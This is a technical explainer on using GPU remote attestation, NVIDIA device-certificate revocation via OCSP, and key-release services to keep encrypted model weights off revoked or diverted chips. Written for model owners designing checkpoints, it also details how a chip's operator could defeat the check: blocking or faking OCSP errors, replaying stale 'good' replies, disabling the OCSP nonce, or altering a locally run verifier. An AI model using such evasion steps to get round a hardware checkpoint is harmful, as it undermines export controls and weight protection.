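# Attestation verifiers and key-release services as checkpoints for revoked AI chips

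## What attestation verifiers and key-release services do

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party which hardware and software it is running. A company that owns an AI model can use it to control where the model runs. The company encrypts the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and sends them to a computer that someone else operates. A key-release service holds the decryption key and releases it only if that computer, including its graphics processors (GPUs), passes attestation. Some companies already do this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists as a customer Deepgram, a speech-AI company that keeps the weights of its voice models encrypted while the models run in regulated on-premises environments.

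Part of the check concerns the GPU's device certificate, a signed statement that ties the chip's built-in signing key to its manufacturer. The manufacturer can revoke that certificate, for instance on learning that smugglers have taken the chip to a country its export licence did not cover. Revocation changes a record on the manufacturer's server but nothing in the chip, which goes on computing as before. It therefore restricts the chip's use only if someone checks the record and something the user needs is withheld as a result. The verifier, the service that checks what the machine reports about itself, looks up the record, and the owner of the encrypted weights can withhold the decryption key.

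### Confidential computing on a GPU

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), data in use remained at risk. A processor needs a model's weights unencrypted to compute with them, and whoever administers the machine can ordinarily read its memory. Confidential computing moves the work into a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and whose state the hardware can attest. The model owner, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes as usually the organisation that trained the model, can then put its weights on someone else's server without giving the server's operator a copy.

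A GPU cannot provide confidential computing alone. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) states that on NVIDIA's H100 it "cannot operate independently" of the equivalent protection on the CPU. NVIDIA leaves many details of the H100's design undocumented, so the researchers reconstructed how its confidential computing works by instrumenting the company's drivers and reading its patents.

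A GPU is an accelerator, so the program, weights and commands start out in the CPU's memory, and a driver running on the CPU configures the chip. The protected zone therefore begins with a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key unique to that machine. Neither the host's administrators nor the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read that memory. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU's confidential mode requires one or the other.

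The host then assigns the GPU to that virtual machine. The virtual machine's driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same secret without sending it. They need the key because an intruder could tap the PCIe bus between the CPU and GPU. Usually, the virtual machine places encrypted data in a "bounce buffer" in ordinary unprotected memory, and the GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation, can encrypt data on the link itself if the CPU, firmware and drivers support it.

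Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives any and has full privileges to configure the GPU. A model owner would learn rather little from checking only the GPU, and so has to check both.

### The device certificate

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip. Gu and colleagues describe this key as unique, immutable, and accessible to only one security processor inside the GPU. Outsiders cannot tell from this key alone that NVIDIA made the chip, so NVIDIA signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips. Anyone who trusts NVIDIA's own key can then recognise reports from that chip.

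*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls such a certificate an endorsement. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the document, which supplies the vocabulary that NVIDIA and others now use. A verifier that stores the manufacturer's key can assess every device the manufacturer vouches for without a list of individual chips. The manufacturer can revoke one chip's endorsement without affecting the others. To check for revocation, a verifier can query NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service, which, according to NVIDIA's licence terms, indicates whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. Because the identity key is stored in fuses, there is no obvious way to replace it if it leaks.

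### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation among three roles. The attester, here the confidential virtual machine and its GPU, produces evidence, which is a signed set of claims about its own hardware and software. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values for known-good systems and issues a result. The relying party, here the key-release service, acts on that result. In one use case they describe, protecting a machine-learning model, a protected environment in a device goes through attestation, and a service then releases either the model or a key to an encrypted copy already on the device. They count the customer who bought the device among the possible attackers.

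Owners, typically administrators, write the rules for the verifier and the relying party. The verifier's rules determine which evidence it accepts, and the relying party's rules determine which results are good enough. In a key-release system, the relying party's rules are the release policy, which the model owner controls.

The verifier can therefore reject evidence that relies on a revoked certificate, or it can report the certificate's status among its claims and leave the relying party to refuse. Birkholz and colleagues allow for both, since a result may be a bare yes or no or a richer set of claims. A bare "no" looks the same whether NVIDIA revoked the certificate or the operator installed an unapproved driver, so a model owner who wants to treat those cases differently needs the claims. With either kind of result, the relying party distrusts the device by default and gives it nothing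 until an authentic result satisfies its policy.

Evidence and results can take two routes. In the *background-check model*, which Birkholz and colleagues liken to an employer contacting an applicant's former employers, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and passes it to the relying party. The attester can reuse that result with several relying parties.

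For revocation, the two approaches differ in timing. A key-release service that forwards the evidence to a verifier itself gets a result produced for that request. A passport issued in the morning may still be accepted in the afternoon, after the manufacturer has revoked the certificate, unless the relying party requires a more recent passport.

### One release, step by step

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, shows how these roles fit together in a real product line. It describes how the parts should behave but includes no measurements of how they actually behave. NVIDIA presents the design as a way to protect both the model owner's weights and the customer's data. A model owner can protect its weights by serving the model through a cloud API, but its customers must then send their data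 out. A customer can keep its data in-house by running an open-weight model, but the weights of such a model aren't secret. Under the reference architecture, the customer runs the proprietary model on infrastructure it controls without ever seeing the unencrypted weights, and the model owner never sees the prompts or answers.

The sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* begins well before any GPU is involved. The model owner builds and signs the software image that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator of the servers register reference values for the virtual machine, the image, the GPU's state and the rules governing the runtime. The encrypted weights can then be sent to the customer's site, where anyone who copies them from the disk gets ciphertext.

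Kubernetes, which distributes workloads across a cluster of servers, then assigns the job to a machine with confidential GPUs. A component called Kata starts the job inside a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures the loaded software by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of it. When the job needs the weights, a program inside the virtual machine requests the key.

The request alone is not enough. An agent in the virtual machine first obtains a nonce, a number the verifier generates afresh each time, and collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the software and its identity. The evidence must include the nonce, because otherwise an operator could record one report from a machine that passes verification and replay it indefinitely from one that would fail.

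The key-release service passes the evidence to an attestation service. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, that service can delegate the specialised hardware checks to an outside verifier, such as the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or Intel Trust Authority. The verifier should detect revocation at this step. According to NVIDIA, it rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, an unapproved GPU state and "revoked collateral". Collateral means the certificates and other supporting data that a verifier consults alongside the evidence, which would naturally include a GPU's device certificate.

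If the evidence passes, the service returns an attestation token, a signed statement of the results, to the agent in the virtual machine. The agent uses the token to request the key it needs. NVIDIA's flow therefore combines the background-check route, in which the relying party forwards the evidence, with the passport route, in which the attester carries a token. The key-release service also evaluates its policy at this stage. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee, the open-source key-release software in the Confidential Containers project, by default denies requests from clients that have not presented valid evidence.

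When the policy allows it, the service fetches the key from storage and sends it over a secure channel into the virtual machine. The software there decrypts the weights inside protected memory, passes them to the GPU over the encrypted session and starts answering requests. Because the key goes to the virtual machine rather than the GPU, the GPU's certificate matters only as one item in the evidence for the whole machine.

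In this design, a key-release service refuses a request by withholding the key, so the weights stay encrypted and that model does not start. The GPU stays on, and its operator can still use it for any other work.

Where a revoked chip is refused depends on the deployment. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* assigns the verifier and the key-release service to the model owner, who may hire a delegate to run them. In NVIDIA's edition of the architecture for plain virtual machines, a chapter also titled *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the model owner upload its keys and policy to a key management system on the customer's premises, so the system that would refuse a revoked chip is at the same site as the chip. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats the architecture does not protect against, so the refusal is only as reliable as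 the control over that system.

### Leaked keys and diverted chips

A manufacturer might revoke a GPU's certificate because the chip's signing key has leaked, which directly threatens the weights. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise attestation keys can forge evidence. In the system above, an operator with a stolen GPU key could connect a device of his own making to an otherwise genuine virtual machine. The device answers the attestation request with a report that describes a well-configured GPU in confidential mode, signed with the stolen key. Because the signature is valid and the measurements match, the key-release service sends the key, and the virtual machine passes the weights to the fake GPU over the session that was supposed to protect them. Of the checks in the sequence, the certificate status check is best able to catch this.

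The manufacturer might also revoke a certificate because the chip was diverted to a buyer or country it was not licensed for. The chip's key and firmware may still be sound, in which case it can enter confidential mode, report its state accurately and keep the weights from its operator as well as a lawfully sold chip can. Diversion by itself therefore gives the model owner no security reason to withhold the decryption key.

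A smuggler's customer has the chip in hand and can attack it physically. Birkholz and colleagues treat possession as a reason to trust devices on one's own premises and not those that others own, but the reference architecture places GPUs in customers' hands anyway. NVIDIA excludes physical attack from what the architecture protects against, whoever owns the server. Gu and colleagues also exclude sophisticated methods, such as opening the chip package to probe its memory, from the threat model, noting that they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A buyer whom no one holds accountable may be more likely to try such attacks. This is an indirect reason for some caution about diverted chips, and it applies to any customer the model owner has not vetted.

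The published designs suggest that certificate status checks were added to attestation to deal with untrustworthy hardware, including leaked keys, rather than smuggling. The evidence is circumstantial because NVIDIA does not explain its reasons for each check. It lists revoked collateral with stale evidence and unexpected firmware, which are signs that a machine may not be what it reports. The threats it names are prying administrators, theft of weights from storage, key extraction and the use of debugging tools, not smuggled hardware. NVIDIA also says GPU attestation is meant to establish that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware, which is also true of a diverted chip.

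Birkholz and colleagues argue that an endorsement helps to authenticate a device but is not necessarily sufficient to authorise it. For example, a company may want to admit only the laptops it legally owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. By that logic, a diverted GPU would keep its valid certificate but fail a separate check, such as whether it is on a list of chips whose owners the model owner knows.

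If a manufacturer revokes certificates both for chips whose evidence could be forged and for diverted chips, a model owner can't tell from the revocation alone which reason applies. If NVIDIA begins to revoke the certificates of diverted chips, a model owner who rejects revoked certificates to guard against forged evidence will also turn away diverted chips, without having decided anything about export controls.

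## Finding out whether a GPU's certificate has been revoked

A GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked still sends that certificate with its evidence, and the certificate's signature still verifies. A verifier therefore has to identify the certificates that the GPU's report relies on, check with NVIDIA's server whether any have been revoked, and confirm that the reply is genuine.

### The chain of five certificates

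The device certificate is part of a chain, in which each certificate's key is used to sign the certificate below it. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, and the verifier already has a copy of it. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software, a GPU's chain must contain five certificates. If it has any other number, the check fails, and NVIDIA advises the user to reinstall the driver or try a different version.

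NVIDIA (2023) publishes the root and two levels of intermediate certificates for its devices. Its documentation for related products suggests what the other two certificates in the chain are. For the security chips in its switch trays, NVIDIA holds the root and second-level authorities centrally, and third-level authorities tied to its manufacturing facilities certify individual devices. On the ConnectX-9 network card, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory writes a fourth certificate into protected memory, and the card generates more each time it starts. If GPUs follow this pattern, the fourth certificate is the device certificate and the fifth covers a key that the GPU creates at start-up to sign its reports. NVIDIA's verifiers also compare a firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report, which makes most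 sense if part of the chain depends on the firmware the GPU is running.

A GPU fails the check if any certificate in its chain is revoked. To single out one smuggled GPU, NVIDIA therefore has to revoke that GPU's own certificate. Revoking a third-level certificate would make every GPU whose chain includes it fail.

The verifier follows the signatures up to the root before it checks for revocation. A chain that ends anywhere else doesn't belong to an NVIDIA device, and NRAS, NVIDIA's verification service, has a separate error code for such chains.

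### Querying NVIDIA's server

NVIDIA opened its OCSP service in July 2023. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service at first covered the H100's device certificates and the certificates behind its driver and firmware manifests, and in August 2024 NVIDIA added the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs to one another. The release notes list no GPU newer than the H100, so anyone planning a checkpoint for Blackwell chips should confirm with a live query that the service covers them.

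NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025, software would need an API key to check a certificate's status. That same month, it changed how software must present the key. Older versions don't support the change, so an outdated verifier may get no status for any chip, revoked or not. A verifier run elsewhere still depends on NVIDIA, since even Intel's local GPU verifier gets certificate status from NVIDIA's services.

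The standard RFC 6960, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), defines the protocol. A verifier sends a hash of the issuer's name, a hash of the issuer's public key, and the certificate's serial number, rather than the certificate itself. The server returns a signed reply with a status for each serial number in the request.

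Before accepting an OCSP reply, the verifier must confirm that the reply concerns the right certificate, that its signature is valid, and that the signer had authority to answer for the certificate's issuer. The issuer can sign the reply itself or delegate the job to a server by giving it a certificate marked for OCSP signing. The verifier may also trust a signer that its own administrator has configured.

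The reply must also be current. It gives the latest time at which the status was known to be correct and, usually, a time by which newer information will be available. The first time must be "sufficiently recent", which the standard does not quantify, and the second must be in the future. In the sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, the two times are exactly a day apart. Servers may sign replies in advance and reuse them, so a verifier that accepts any unexpired reply could pass a chip in the evening based on a "good" reply from that morning, even if NVIDIA revoked the chip at noon. Some verifiers also cache status data to reduce queries.

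A verifier can narrow this gap by putting a nonce in its OCSP request, which the server then includes in its signed reply. Because the reply must have been signed after the request was made, an old one can't be reused. This nonce is separate from the one sent to the GPU and returned in the attestation report. The standard makes the OCSP nonce optional, so to get this protection a verifier has to send one and reject any reply that doesn't return it.

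NVIDIA's sample command runs the OpenSSL tool with options that skip verification of the reply and omit the nonce. That is adequate for looking at a reply by hand, but a checkpoint built on this command would accept a forged "good" reply. The sample also checks a different kind of certificate from the one that matters for a smuggled GPU. The sample's certificate comes from an authority named "NVIDIA Reference Value", which, judging by its name, signs reference manifests, the lists of measurements that approved software should produce.

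The sample does show how NVIDIA delegates signing. The server's certificate was issued directly by the authority that issued the certificate being checked, as the standard requires. It is valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, and includes an extension that lets verifiers trust the server for that whole period without checking whether its certificate has been revoked. Santesson and colleagues warn that, with this extension, theft of the server's key is as serious as theft of the key an authority uses to sign its revocation lists, and note that issuers may prefer to give such certificates very short lifetimes. Anyone who stole the server's key could sign "good" responses for any certificate from that issuer until the server's certificate expired.

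### What "good", "revoked" and "unknown" mean

A reply of "good" means, at a minimum, that no certificate with that serial number and within its validity period is currently revoked. It doesn't necessarily mean that the issuer issued such a certificate. A thief who stole the key of a third-level NVIDIA authority could sign a certificate for a fake GPU, using a serial number that NVIDIA never assigned. The signatures would lead to the genuine root, and a server that only looks the number up in a list of revoked certificates would return "good".

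The 2013 standard lets issuers catch this by having their servers return "revoked" for any serial number the issuer has no record of. Santesson and colleagues chose that answer because it leads the verifier to reject the certificate, whereas "unknown" would let it look for the status elsewhere. This is optional, since some servers don't know which numbers their issuer has assigned. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* does not specify whether its server uses "revoked" this way.

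"Revoked" ordinarily means that the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, either permanently or temporarily. A temporary withdrawal carries the reason code for a certificate hold. A server that reports a never-issued certificate as revoked must give the same reason code, but it must also date the revocation to 1 January 1970 and attach a marker showing that it uses the wider meaning of "revoked". A verifier therefore needs the full reply, not just the reason code, to distinguish a certificate that NVIDIA has put on hold from a serial number that NVIDIA never issued.

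A chip can be reported as revoked even when nobody suspects that particular chip. If a server's operator knows that an authority's private key has leaked, the server may report every certificate from that authority as revoked. The chips that depend on those certificates may be in lawful hands and working normally, but verifiers can no longer reliably tell them from forgeries.

"Unknown" means that the server has no information about the certificate, usually because it doesn't handle certificates from the issuer named in the request. A verifier might get this answer for a genuine GPU if it sent the query to the wrong server or if NVIDIA has not yet added the product to the service, so the answer is not evidence of a problem with the chip.

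Sometimes a revocation lookup returns no status. The server may return an error instead, for example because the request was malformed, the server is temporarily unable to answer or the caller lacks authorisation. Errors are unsigned, so someone who controls the network between verifier and server can fake one, or block the query, even though he can't forge a signed "good". The operator of a revoked GPU would prefer the lookup to fail, and may be able to make it fail if the verifier runs on his premises. Whether he gains anything depends on how the key-release service treats a missing status.

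### The certificate fields in version 3 claims

The model owner normally sees only the verifier's summary of this exchange, in the attestation token. NVIDIA has defined three versions of the claims, which differ considerably in what they reveal about revocation. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, version 2 uses a single true-or-false value for the validity of the GPU's certificate chain, its link to NVIDIA, expiry, revocation and the firmware identifier, so a "false" could mean that any of these checks failed.

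Version 3 separates these results. NRAS and both of NVIDIA's attestation software kits, for Python and C++, can produce it. An overall token records whether attestation succeeded and contains a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint, of a more detailed set of claims. The certificate fields are in the detailed set, so software that reads only the overall token learns that a GPU failed but not why. For the GPU's own chain, the fields sit together under `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain`:

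| Field | Possible values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-cert-expiration-date` | A date | When the certificate expires |
| `x-nvidia-cert-status` | valid, expired, invalid, revoked | The verifier's finding on the certificate |
| `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` | good, revoked, unknown | The status that the OCSP server returned |
| `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches` | true, false | Whether the replies for the whole chain returned the verifier's nonce |
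| `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-response-valid` | true, false | Whether a trusted server signed the replies for the whole chain |
| `x-nvidia-cert-revocation-reason` | A reason code | Why the issuer revoked the certificate, where it has |

The two status fields overlap, but a model owner needs both. NVIDIA defines "invalid" in the first field as "not valid or unknown", so only the OCSP field distinguishes a broken certificate from an unrecognised one. However, the OCSP field has no value for an expired certificate.

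The fields describe the certificate chain as a whole and don't identify which of its five certificates is at fault. If NVIDIA revoked a single GPU's certificate, the result for that GPU would look the same as if NVIDIA had revoked the third-level authority above it. A model owner with many customers might notice the difference if a large batch of GPUs failed on the same day.

Version 3 includes the reason code but neither the revocation date nor the marker for the wider meaning of "revoked". If NVIDIA's server reports never-issued certificates as revoked with the hold reason, a key-release service that sees this result cannot tell from the token whether NVIDIA suspended a real GPU's certificate or never issued it. A policy that treats a hold as a mild, temporary problem would then be lenient toward a forgery. The issuer may also give no reason, since the standard makes it optional.

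Holds also have their own claim, `x-nvidia-attestation-warning`. According to NVIDIA, the verifier fills it in when a certificate is revoked with the reason `CERT_HOLD`. This suggests that NVIDIA expects some users to treat a hold less severely than a permanent revocation, though the documentation doesn't specify whether a GPU on hold still passes overall. The claim's format is not quite clear either, because NVIDIA describes it as a message but gives its possible values as true and false. Anyone writing software to read it should look at a real token first.

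### Certificates that never expire

Most certificates end by expiring, without anyone having to act. A website's certificate lasts for a limited period, and an issuer that loses confidence in the holder can decline to renew it. In a sample version 3 result, however, a GPU's certificate has an expiry date of 9999-12-31, the conventional date for a certificate with no planned end.

If that date is typical of NVIDIA's GPUs, NVIDIA can't rely on a smuggled chip's certificate expiring. It has to revoke that certificate or one above it, and keep the revocation record for as long as anyone might rely on the chip. An issuer can usually drop the record once a revoked certificate expires, because verifiers will reject it anyway, but these certificates would effectively never expire. If NVIDIA lost the record or shut down the server, the certificate would again look valid to any verifier that didn't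 require a status reply.

Issuers of device certificates don't always support revocation. A related standard, the IETF's *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* (2024), lets an issuer mark a certificate as having no revocation information, so verifiers skip the check. The RFC Editor's summary of the standard mentions long-lived certificates that never expire and are never revoked. NVIDIA does run a status service for its device certificates, which makes a checkpoint for revoked GPUs possible.

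### A revoked GPU and a revoked driver

GPU attestation also relies on certificates that are not tied to an individual chip. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with two reference manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA signs both manifests and can revoke the certificates behind those signatures, for instance to retire a driver with a security flaw. Version 3 has separate groups of fields for the driver manifest, the VBIOS manifest and the GPU. Each group uses the same field names, so a policy that reads the wrong group would treat an outdated driver as a revoked chip, or vice versa.

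If a driver or VBIOS manifest has been revoked, NVIDIA instructs the user to switch to a version that isn't revoked. An operator can do that in an afternoon, and the GPU will then pass. If a certificate in the GPU's own chain has been revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using "the current device or software" and obtain a replacement. The mention of software is a little puzzling, because changing the driver doesn't change the device certificate. The guide for both software kits, also titled *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, is clearer about expired and invalid certificates. It says the user should update if the certificate belongs to a manifest and find another device if it belongs to the GPU.

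NVIDIA wrote this advice for people who want attestation to succeed. The only remedy it offers them is replacement, and it describes no way to contest a revocation. A company that bought a diverted GPU in good faith would have to raise the problem with NVIDIA or the seller.

A GPU can also fail attestation when NVIDIA has revoked nothing. NVIDIA keeps H100-generation GPUs with faulty memory in service by programming fuses to permanently disable the faulty channels, which changes the measurements in the attestation report. Drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so the measurements fail to match. NVIDIA says this is not a security vulnerability. A model owner who treated every failed attestation as a sign of smuggling would accuse customers whose GPUs had only been repaired.

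### When NRAS returns an error instead

NRAS can report certificate problems through error codes as well as claims. Its codes for the OCSP lookup, listed in the Python guide, are:

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | `ERROR_DURING_OCSP_QUERY` | NRAS couldn't create the request or reach the OCSP service |
| 5002 | `CERTIFICATE_STATUS_REVOKED` | The OCSP service returned "revoked" |
| 5003 | `CERTIFICATE_STATUS_UNKNOWN` | The OCSP service returned "unknown" |

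According to NVIDIA, NRAS returns an error code "along with an empty claim". This seems inconsistent with version 3 of the claims, which NVIDIA says applies to NRAS and which includes the value "revoked". If a revoked certificate always produced code 5002 and an empty claim, no NRAS token would ever contain that value.

The error list may describe older behaviour, from when a verifier could report revocation only in a true-or-false claim. But the list isn't confined to the oldest version, since it includes a code for an invalid claims version, and an overlap between codes and claims doesn't prove that one replaced the other. NRAS version 1 already had both a claim and an error code for a mismatched nonce. The "revoked" value may also appear only when NVIDIA's software kits verify a GPU locally. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't settle the question, so a key-release service should be ready for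 either a token whose certificate status is "revoked" or code 5002 with no usable claims. A policy that refuses a key only when it finds the word "revoked" would miss the second.

The codes are less informative than version 3 in one respect. The description of code 5002 refers only to "the certificate", which could be the GPU's or a manifest's. An operator would have to investigate further to know whether to replace the hardware or update the driver.

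Their numbering could also mislead. Codes 5001 to 5003 share a range with internal server errors and failed downloads, which are worth retrying. Code 5001 is worth retrying too, but 5002 is a definite answer, and software that retried every code in the 5000s would keep resubmitting a revoked chip. The software kits also retry automatically. If a network problem persists, they abandon the verification and return an error, so an outage at NVIDIA leaves every GPU without a result and doesn't cause any to be reported as revoked.

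### Grounds for revocation and known cases

NVIDIA's rules for revoking certificates belong in its certificate policy, the document that sets out how an issuer manages certificates. NVIDIA lists "Certificate Policies" on the website for its device certificates. A model owner who wants to know whether NVIDIA may revoke a GPU's certificate because the GPU was smuggled should start there, since the technical documentation doesn't answer the question. In 2023 the site's section for reporting issues had a single entry, "Report Compromise". That fits the security purpose of revocation, but it doesn't limit the grounds on which NVIDIA may revoke a certificate.

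Unless NVIDIA published a convention for using reason codes, a model owner could not tell from the code that a certificate had been revoked because the chip was diverted. NVIDIA's claims documentation lists one reason code, for a hold. The general standard for certificates has others, including codes for a compromised key and a withdrawn privilege, but none for an export violation. For a diverted chip, NVIDIA could use the code for a withdrawn privilege, use a hold while it investigates, or give no reason.

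NVIDIA's release notes for the OCSP service, its troubleshooting guides and its claims documentation mention no case of a GPU whose certificate it revoked. This is weak evidence that there has been none, because an OCSP server only answers queries about particular serial numbers. An outsider would need the GPUs' serial numbers to count NVIDIA's revocations, whereas anyone can download a published certificate revocation list and count its entries. The owner of a revoked GPU would find out when trying to attest it, but a smuggler's customer has little reason to announce the result.

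## Choosing who runs the verifier

The verifier queries NVIDIA's OCSP server while it checks the rest of a GPU's evidence. A model owner who chooses a verifier therefore also chooses who makes that query and could leave it out. NVIDIA runs a verifier as a cloud service, NRAS, and Intel runs one that covers both the CPU and the GPU. Anyone can run NVIDIA's verification software on their own machines. NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of certificate statuses and reference manifests on a customer's premises.

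| Arrangement | Who checks the GPU's evidence | Source of revocation status | Who can change or skip the check | Without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's OCSP service | NVIDIA, though callers can choose to accept some certificates on hold | No result |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA, or Intel if it uses its local GPU verifier | NVIDIA's OCSP service | Intel and NVIDIA | No result |
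| NVIDIA's software, run locally | Whoever runs the software | NVIDIA's OCSP service, directly or through a cache | Whoever runs the software | Cached replies work until they expire |
| Trust Outpost | The customer, on its own premises | NVIDIA's OCSP replies, from a cache | The customer | Cached replies work until they expire |

### NVIDIA's cloud service

The GPU's operator or the key-release service sends the GPU's report and certificates to NRAS over the internet and receives a signed token. Before returning the token, NRAS gets the reference manifests from NVIDIA's RIM service and the certificate statuses from NVIDIA's OCSP service, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA.

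The GPU's operator has little room to interfere, because the comparison takes place on NVIDIA's servers and editing the token would break its signature. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS adds that the service runs in an attested enclave, which should also protect it from the staff of the cloud that hosts it.

Callers control one part of the revocation check. NVIDIA puts the certificates behind the manifests of pre-release drivers on hold, and until December 2024 NRAS passed them anyway. Since then, according to NVIDIA's release notes, a caller who wants them to pass has had to add the header `X-NVIDIA-OCSP-ALLOW-CERT-HOLD` to the request. NVIDIA describes the header only in connection with drivers and doesn't specify whether it also admits a GPU whose own certificate is on hold. If it does, an operator who fetches his own token and passes it to the key-release service could get a suspended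 GPU through. If the key-release service called NRAS itself, the operator couldn't choose to add the header.

With each NRAS request, NVIDIA collects the caller's IP address and the GPU's unique identity and certificates. If the customer's machine calls NRAS directly, NVIDIA can tell from the address roughly where the chip is, unless the customer hides the address. If the model owner forwards the evidence, NVIDIA sees the model owner's address instead. NVIDIA says it uses the data for providing the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting, and promises to delete it when it's no longer needed for those purposes. It doesn't mention looking for diverted chips, although "security" could cover that.

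For commercial use, NVIDIA requires a paid licence, which comes with a service-level agreement. It offers the same services free for research and development, but provides them "AS-IS" and bans production use (NVIDIA, 2025). A model owner who built a production checkpoint on the free service would break the terms and have no assurance that the service would stay up.

### Intel Trust Authority and composite attestation

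NRAS covers only NVIDIA's hardware, so a model owner who uses it needs another verifier for the CPU and its confidential virtual machine. Intel Trust Authority handles the CPU and GPUs in one request, which Intel (2026) calls composite attestation. Software in the virtual machine collects a report from the CPU and from each of up to eight GPUs, then sends them to Intel. Intel verifies the CPU's report itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. When NRAS returns its token, Intel checks the certificate behind the token's signature and copies NVIDIA's results into the `nvgpu` section of its own token, so the model owner has a single token to evaluate.

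Intel's service and NRAS examine different hardware, so although Intel describes them as two independent verifiers, the model owner gets only one check of the GPU. If NRAS passed a revoked GPU by mistake, Intel's token would contain the same mistake.

The results for the two processors can also differ. In Intel's sample composite token, the overall GPU result is true, but the CPU's status is `OutOfDate`, with six Intel security advisories listed against it. A key-release service that read only the GPU section would miss the CPU's status.

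Composite attestation needs both companies' services to work. If NRAS is down or times out, Intel returns an error and issues no token, even for a CPU that would have passed. A long delay can have the same effect, because the nonce in the request may expire before NRAS answers. Intel advises developers to build in retries. This is the safe way for a checkpoint to fail, since an operator without a token gets no key, but an NRAS outage can also stop a lawful customer from starting a model.

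To reduce this dependence, Intel Trust Authority can use a local GPU verifier, which examines the GPU evidence without calling NRAS. The verifier still takes its reference manifests and certificate statuses from NVIDIA. In June 2026 Intel was still improving the verifier's error handling and planned to make it match that of NRAS in later releases. Until then, the two verifiers might respond differently to a revoked certificate or a failed lookup, so a policy that a model owner has tested against NRAS results may not behave the same way with Intel's local verifier.

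Intel sees the reports from both processors, and its sample tokens include an identifying number for each GPU. In the usual composite arrangement, NVIDIA also receives the GPU evidence, but the request comes from Intel's service, so NVIDIA probably sees Intel's network address rather than the customer's.

### Running NVIDIA's software locally

NVIDIA's command-line attestation tool, `nvattest`, verifies locally unless the user selects the remote verifier (NVIDIA, *Command Reference*). NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a single component that both collects the GPU's evidence and checks it, using reference values and certificate statuses from NVIDIA's cloud.

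A customer that runs the verifier on its own server is checking itself, and could change the software to report "good" for every GPU. This wouldn't require reverse-engineering, because NVIDIA publishes its Python kit under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification. Signing the result doesn't help much by itself, because a local verifier can only sign with a key available to the machine it runs on, whereas NRAS signs with a key on NVIDIA's servers.

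One way around this is for the model owner to require the verifier to run inside the confidential virtual machine and use the CPU's attestation to confirm that the software is the approved version. This works only if the measurement also covers the verifier's settings, because changing them can change the result even when the program is unmodified.

The other way is to move the check to the model owner's own server. The tool can read evidence from a live GPU, or from a file if the user supplies the nonce used to collect it. A customer's machine could therefore send its evidence to the key-release service, which would run NVIDIA's software. The model owner would control every part of the check except the status data, without sending the evidence to NRAS.

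NVIDIA learns less from a local check than from one done through NRAS. It can identify the GPU from the serial number in an OCSP request and see the address the request came from, but it doesn't receive the GPU's measurements. Whoever runs the verifier sees the full evidence.

### Settings that local operators control

The most obvious setting is the address of the OCSP server. The `nvattest` option `--ocsp-url` specifies it, as does the environment variable `NVAT_OCSP_RESPONSE_BASE_URL`, documented in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. An operator may change the address for a legitimate reason, such as sending queries through a cache on the premises. An operator who wants to hide a revocation could use his own server to return an error or replay a "good" reply from before the revocation, but the server can't forge a new "good" reply.

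The OCSP nonce prevents the replay, but a local operator can turn it off. The documentation of NVIDIA's Python kit, reproduced in *nv-attestation-sdk* by the software-security company Socket, lists a function named `set_ocsp_nonce_disabled`. The kit includes the nonce by default. The function applies only to local GPU attestation, so a caller can't use it to make NRAS omit the nonce. The version 3 claims record whether the nonce matched, so a model owner who trusts the software that wrote the claims can require a match.

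An operator can also cache OCSP replies and choose how long to keep them, but NVIDIA's client won't keep a reply past the next-update time that NVIDIA signed. To keep it longer, the operator would have to alter the client's code.

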